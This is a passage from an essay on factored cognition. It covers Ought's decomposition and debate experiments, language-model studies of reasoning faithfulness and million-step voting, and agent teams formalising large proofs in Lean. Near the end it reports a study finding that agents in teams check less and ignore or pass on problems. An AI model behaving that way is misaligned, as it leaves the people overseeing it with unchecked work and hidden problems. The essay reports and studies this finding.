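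Ought had other reasons too. If an expert, or an AI system trained directly on results, can already give a good answer, there is little point in producing it again by decomposition. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a sudoku. And a learning system can learn which of two imperfect attempts is worse when a judge compares them, but not from a demonstration of good work.

These are sensible reasons for someone who wants to train useful systems, but acting on them changed the question Ought was studying. When Ought moved on from factored generation, the kind of factored cognition that iterated amplification depends on, it had little evidence about it beyond Relay and a handful of short sessions.

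In the new game, a judge had to decide what the author of an album review on the music site Pitchfork thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never the whole review. Two experts who had read it each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. A different judge then decided which reply was honest, asking further questions if necessary, and so on until some judge chose without asking anything. The experts could lie about everything except what the review said and where in the text it said it.

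Stuhlmüller illustrated the method in a 2019 talk with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The root question is whether the plan could have worked. One expert answers that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Someone who knows nothing about the project can't choose between these answers. One argument for the second is that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material. Further down the tree, a judge has to decide whether the programme's makers doubted that a full-size version would work. One expert quotes a passage about the material being bulletproof, and the other quotes a passage saying that the makers built a small boat but doubted an aircraft carrier was possible. The judge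 can easily choose between these, and judges higher in the tree can rely on that choice.

In the real games, Ought had still not shown by October 2019 that judges reliably picked the honest answer, though more than 60 people were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments divided among 22 people, and never reached an answer to the root question. Yet 42 subquestions is not many, since a tree has that many after two levels if the first judge asks six and the judge of each reply asks six more.

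Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree to explore one path through the tree and concede everything else. This version is much more like debate, and it depends on the honest expert knowing where the crucial disagreement lies. An expert who has just read an album review usually knows this, but nobody does in an obfuscated argument like the one about the 600-digit number.

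Ought had also hoped that people playing to win would discover good ways of questioning the experts. They invented some tactics, but many suited only the particular rules or album reviews. Ought decided that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate on developing strategies. Christiano and William Saunders proposed always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide between the answers, and then following it. This is Stuhlmüller's planning question, except that one of the people answering it is trying to deceive the judge. Another proposal was to have the experts set out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format before any checking began. Ought thought none of the proposals was sufficient alone.

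This is the closest Ought's experiments came to testing who finds the split. These players had months to look for good decompositions and found none that Ought thought would carry over to other subjects, so its staff took over the search. A few dozen part-time players are a tiny group compared with the trees proponents had in mind, but they had this difficulty even with an ordinary task, working out whether a critic liked an album.

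### Checking arguments about film reviews

In its next experiment, published in January 2020, Ought supplied the decomposition in advance and tested only whether isolated people could check it. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a root claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence for it.

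The trees came in three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw it with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, some judges checked whether quotes supported a subclaim, and others checked whether the subclaims, if true, supported the root claim.

Ought combined the judgements with a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step in its tree passed. At least four people judged each step, and Ought compared the estimate at a chosen percentile with a threshold to decide whether the step passed. For example, if four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. With a threshold of 50%, the step fails, so the whole claim fails.

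This rule makes sense when someone may be cheating, because exposing one flaw is enough to reject a false claim. But it can also reject honest arguments. If each sound step has an independent 90% chance of passing, a true claim with four steps, about the average at depth 2, passes 66% of the time, and one with 20 steps passes only 12% of the time. Larger trees would need far more reliable judgements at each step.

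Ought analysed 49 trees and 2,722 judgements. Its counts for the two shallower depths include two more trees that had too few judgements at depth 2.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, so the judges at depth 0 were more or less guessing, and the evidence at the other depths helped. But Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. At depth 2 it chose the 1st percentile, which is close to the most sceptical judge's estimate, and a threshold of 23%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 drops to 0.55. Changing the settings can therefore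 remove as much accuracy as the whole tree had added. Accuracy depends this heavily on the settings because judges gave very different estimates for the same step.

If decomposition works as its proponents hope, deeper trees should do better. With depth-2 trees, judges accepted one more true claim and rejected one more false one than with depth-1 trees. Ought did not consider this a clear difference, even though the setup gave depth 2 some advantages. Judges of its root claims could see up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, and the experts, who were Ought employees, had instructions to write claims that suited depth-2 trees.

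The individual mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotes in support were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these might well picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and someone who reads the whole review can tell, for instance because one of them is a college graduate. Ought described the pattern in terms of a claim S, a quote q and the full text t:

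P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quote makes the claim look more likely than not, but the rest of the text makes it very unlikely. Rebuttals were limited to about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other reviews the correction was scattered over the whole text, which might be 5,000 characters long.

Both quotes are genuine, and a judge could reason well about them and still get the wrong answer. A deeper tree might fix this by letting the second expert claim that the activists are adults and support that with separate subclaims, each with its own quote. Ought suggested allowing such rebuttals in future, so this failure is partly due to the experiment's rules and doesn't show that the judgement can't be split.

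A second false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The reviewer was excited by the film's artistic view of history, but the subclaims covered only the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seem to be enough to support the claim. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quote shows that something is missing. Ought examined nine false claims that had got past the judges under one of its settings and found that they had overlooked missing evidence in eight.

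True claims could fail for a related reason. One reviewer expressed a good opinion of a film through a whole paragraph about the small humiliations its heroine suffers. No single sentence in it conveyed much about the film's quality, so the expert had nothing short to quote.

### Larger trees, practised workers and automation

In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller said he hoped to have relatively conclusive evidence within about a year on whether the method could work for limited sets of questions. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the film-review results as part of an effort to learn whether iterated amplification and debate are viable. Dai later asked in a comment there whether these were Ought's final results, since they did not seem very conclusive and he could find nothing newer, but nobody replied. In 2022, Stuhlmüller said that choosing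 the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better.

Ought had wanted to move on to trees of depth 5 and to claims about entire collections of books. The trees it analysed had about four steps, while the hypothesis is about trees with thousands or millions of workspaces. Ought also did not test what workers could do after long practice with one fixed method. Stuhlmüller said the early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research, and that he planned longer ones with contractors. By 2019 many more people were taking part, but Ought was still changing the rules while participants were learning them. The experiments therefore did not test Shah's argument that a team of identical AI systems could perfect one elaborate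 protocol and reuse it everywhere.

The participants also did almost everything by hand. Ought had a separate prototype, built by Derek Elkins, that could record a person's actions and reuse them. Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After he worked through two small examples, the prototype could evaluate any other expression without further help. This put into practice Stuhlmüller's argument that small local steps can run any program. Ought had not built such automation into Relay or Mosaic, so people had to repeat even the most routine steps. If a machine did those steps, a tree might get much deeper than the one 22 people worked on for two months.

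## What language models have shown

### History, 2018 to 2023

Christiano and colleagues ran the first tests with trained models in 2018, using puzzles for which a hand-written program supplied every decomposition. At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a task closer to ordinary intellectual work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3, a language model (a program that has learned to continue text), to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People could judge each step without reading the book, because they only had to compare a summary with the text it was based on. For about 5% of the books, the final summary was as good as a person's. Many of the other summaries read like lists of events. One likely reason is that a passage's importance can depend on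 a later chapter, which the model did not have when it summarised the passage.

Ought turned from testing the hypothesis to building Elicit, a research tool that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues described how they improved such tools. A developer writes a decomposition, runs it, looks for the step that went wrong, and splits or rewrites that step. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about papers in language technology. These are large gains, but people found the decompositions after seeing the failures and making several attempts at each. Elicit became a separate company later in 2023.

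### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

A language model's context is the text it takes as input when it writes. A model that answers each subquestion in a fresh context is context-limited in Ought's sense. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They tested a model of the Claude 1.3 generation on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members.

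In one condition, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In another, it wrote subquestions and answered them, all in one context. In the factored condition, it wrote a list of subquestions and answered each one in a separate context that did not include the original question. It then put the answers into the remaining subquestions and repeated this until it could answer the original question.

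| Measure | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The two sensitivity rows test whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. If it does, damaging the reasoning should change the answer, so higher numbers are better. In the last row, the prompt contained a bias, such as a user suggesting an answer, and a number near zero means the bias did little harm.

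Answering subquestions in separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, two-thirds of the gain from reasoning step by step. A model that saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning scored 79.7%. Step-by-step reasoning added 6.3 points to that score, and factored reasoning added only 2.1. Most of the extra sensitivity to inserted mistakes appears even when the subquestions share one context, so it comes from the question-and-answer format. The resistance to biased prompts comes from isolating the subquestions, because a model can't follow a misleading hint it never sees.

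Here, unlike in most experiments of this kind, the model itself decided how to split each question. But the questions needed only a few steps, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues had prepared 14 worked examples. They kept adding to these as they noticed failures, such as subquestions that made no sense in isolation.

### A million moves without an error

Even a reliable worker will usually fail at a long enough chain of steps. If each step is independently correct with probability p, all s steps are correct with probability pˢ. At p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Relay's longest chain failed because of one wrong line.

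Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by voting on every step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution in one context had managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more.

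In MAKER, each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The next call starts from that position. This is very close to Stuhlmüller's stateless worker, who chooses an action from a snapshot and remembers nothing. For each move, MAKER collects independent replies until one answer has k more votes than any other.

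Suppose there is only one wrong reply in the running. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right reply k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The result is a sequence in which the wrong reply wins by k, and it is less likely than the original by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the odds in favour of the right reply are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and its probability of winning is

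1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct decision by 99. With k = 3, the odds are about 970,000 to 1. Over a million moves, that means about one wrong decision on average, and the whole run succeeds 34% of the time. With k = 4, it succeeds 99% of the time. Even a worker who is wrong once in ten moves would complete the run 98% of the time with k = 8. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical for very long chains.

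Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that made errors on the order of once in 1,000 moves. They set k = 3, so every move took at least three calls. The full run took more than three million calls and finished without a mistake.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they were partly correlated. With independent errors at a rate of one in 1,000, the first two votes on a move should both be wrong about once in the whole run. Without precautions, this happened much more often, because the model repeatedly got some positions wrong. MAKER therefore discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), since long replies were wrong about 10% of the time. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

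Voting also makes things worse when the most common answer is wrong. If workers are right 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers accuracy to 23%. Ought's film-review judges faced this problem when they read a misleading quote without its surrounding text, and asking more judges the same question would have made the wrong verdict more likely.

The largest limitation is that MAKER did not have to find a decomposition. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined a step as one move, and they describe finding good decompositions automatically as an open problem. They also acknowledge that a few lines of code could solve the puzzle. The experiment shows that unreliable workers can accurately carry out a very long decomposition, which makes the universality argument more practical, but it did not test whether they could have found one.

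### How large a subtask should be

The same mathematics gives a rough estimate of how small the subtasks need to be. If each call makes m moves instead of one, all m are right with probability pᵐ, so the system needs more of these longer replies before enough of them agree. For a fixed k, the expected cost rises by a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With one error in 1,000 moves, making 100 moves per call raises the cost by only 10%, but making 1,000 multiplies it by 2.7, and making 10,000 multiplies it by about 22,000.

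So a subtask can safely contain about as many steps as a worker usually completes between errors, and it can grow as models improve. This estimate leaves out two things. Models tend to make more errors as their context fills up, which favours shorter subtasks. But every new worker also has to learn what the task is, which favours longer ones. In the Towers of Hanoi the explanation is short and identical for every move, but in the engineer's laser project, explaining the rest of the design might take longer than the subtask itself.

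### Dividing up a formal proof

In 2026, teams of AI agents (language models that can run commands and pursue a goal over many steps) translated some of the hardest proofs in mathematics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Formal proof suits decomposition unusually well because each step can be checked separately. A formal proof has the same structure as Harth's debate tree, with a computer as the judge. If a theorem follows from three lemmas, Lean can confirm that step before anyone has proved the lemmas, and whoever proves a lemma doesn't need to know about the theorem.

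*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that organises work in this way. An agent may prove a theorem using lemmas that have not yet been proved, and each lemma then becomes a new problem that includes the definitions it needs. One example is Hao Huang's 2019 theorem that if you pick more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one picked corner has √n or more picked neighbours. The proof mainly uses a general fact about matrices, a link between matrices and neighbours, and the properties of one particular matrix. An agent can prove any of these without having heard of the theorem, but the proof can be split this way only because Huang thought of that matrix.

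Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, a person therefore approves the main theorem, its definitions and the most important intermediate results. A separate agent reads only the Lean code and translates it back into ordinary mathematics, which the person compares with the source. In this small working example of factored evaluation, withholding the source is useful because the agent can't use it to fill in what the author meant to write.

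Errors compound in proofs as they do in puzzles, unless every step is checked perfectly. A team led from Tsinghua University formalised four of the main theorems behind the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Han Yangmei (2026), in *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code*, the resulting network has 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies is 458 levels deep, compared with two levels in the trees Ought analysed. A human judge who was right 99% of the time at each level would get the whole 458-level chain right only about once in 100 attempts.

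### What the agents shared and what they inherited

Anthropic used Prove2Me to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents completed the proof in Lean in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. The work was divided into "cards", each containing one theorem statement and eventually its proof. Agents wrote the statements, checked each other's, and proved them.

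Cards are self-contained but not small in Ought's sense. The agents produced about six billion tokens. That is roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the finished proof, more than most novels contain. One proof ran to 7,300 lines.

The agents could also see a graph of which statements were open and what depended on them, search descriptions of everything already proved, and read a shared plan with time estimates for each part. They used this knowledge of the whole project to change the questions as well as to answer them. One agent checked a colleague's estimate that a lemma would take a few days and found that the lemma depended on a deep theorem the project had rated at months of work. On the tenth day, an agent finished in two hours and 16 minutes a step that others had expected to take weeks. It explained that a proof it had written earlier in the run "already contained the hard representation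 theory in disguise". A fresh worker would have had to discover that connection with nothing on the card to suggest it.

Anthropic's early attempts, in which agents had less shared structure, failed. The agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind Prove2Me, concludes that a proof of this size is too large and interconnected for any single agent. The failed attempts are weak evidence for that, since they involved badly coordinated teams rather than a single agent.

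Isolating the subtasks led to duplicated work even in the successful run. Roughly 40% of the theorem statements in Anthropic's proof files are exact copies of statements in other files. One basic lemma, which mathematicians writing a shared library would have proved once, appears in more than 300 files.

For this run, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, and gave only occasional instructions about priorities. The agents relied much more on existing proofs. They followed Andrew Wiles's 1995 argument, as three other mathematicians later set it out, and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. Wiles's proof gave them the large results to combine and their order. The agents found thousands of smaller splits within that outline, far more than Ought's participants managed, but they knew from the start that a proof existed. Anthropic similarly notes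 that AI work on the Riemann hypothesis had produced new mathematics, whereas the novelty here was in the verification.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me, in which one agent led 999 others and they coordinated through an ordinary shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens as the first run and producing a proof a seventh as long. This suggests that capable agents can organise themselves without a specialised platform, although these agents started with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The second run also used a newer model, so it is unclear how much of the savings came from the new arrangement.

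In October 2026, the company Axiom Math finished formalizing the whole classification of finite simple groups in Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the result is about 43.1 million lines long. The published proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint that the agents received at the start, which drew on 139 papers and books and set out 108 milestones. *AI Completes the Largest Mathematical Proof in Human History* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, adds that Axiom divided the work into about 380 smaller tasks. That would average more than 110,000 lines per task, so agents must either have split the tasks much further or worked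 on them for a long time.

Axiom's project also shows what happens when an inherited decomposition is wrong. The team found 34 significant places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument relied on a false claim. Replacing that argument required a new result in group theory. By Huxiu's account, Axiom worked it out with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, building on a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. This is the closest either project came to finding a decomposition that nobody had written down, and human specialists took part.

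### Teams and single long-running agents

Outside mathematics, there is usually no proof checker like Lean to reject a bad step, and how agents treat each other matters more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived colleagues with their own goals. This favours something like Ought's workspaces over the open-ended conversations that Wentworth thought a group of copies of himself would need.

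In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for safety did. Wentworth had argued that copies of a model would reproduce the failures of human institutions, and diffusion of responsibility is a familiar one. The finding also undermines a hope behind large trees, that assigning more workers to checking will produce more checking.

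Very short subtasks are less necessary in practice now that a single agent can work for a long time. Chen and colleagues collected figures on several formalisation projects, including one in which Josef Urban had a single coding agent formalise a large part of topology.

| Project | Agents | Days | Lines of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | 1 | about 14 | 130,000 |
| Linear optimisation textbook | 4 | 7 | 17,000 |
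| Bandit algorithms textbook | 6 | 13 | 151,000 |
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook | 30,000 | 7 | 130,000 |

One agent wrote as many lines in two weeks as 30,000 agent runs wrote in one week. The table can't show that one agent is as good as a swarm, because the subjects differ in difficulty, the models differ, and lines are a poor measure of mathematical progress. Chen and colleagues note that their figures don't separate the effect of better models from that of better organisation. Doing so would take an experiment with the model held fixed, which they leave to future work. But the table shows that a worker no longer has to stop after 15 minutes. An agent with two weeks can work through the first half of a textbook before it attempts a problem in the middle, which is preparation that Stuhlmüller's workers lacked.

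A model still has limited context during a long run. The Tsinghua system's longest single run lasted just over nine days, and the system compressed its records hundreds of times to keep track of its network of statements. Each compression replaces a long history with a shorter one, and whatever the summary omits is no longer in the model's context. Such a run resembles Relay, with the same model taking every turn and relying on its own notes.
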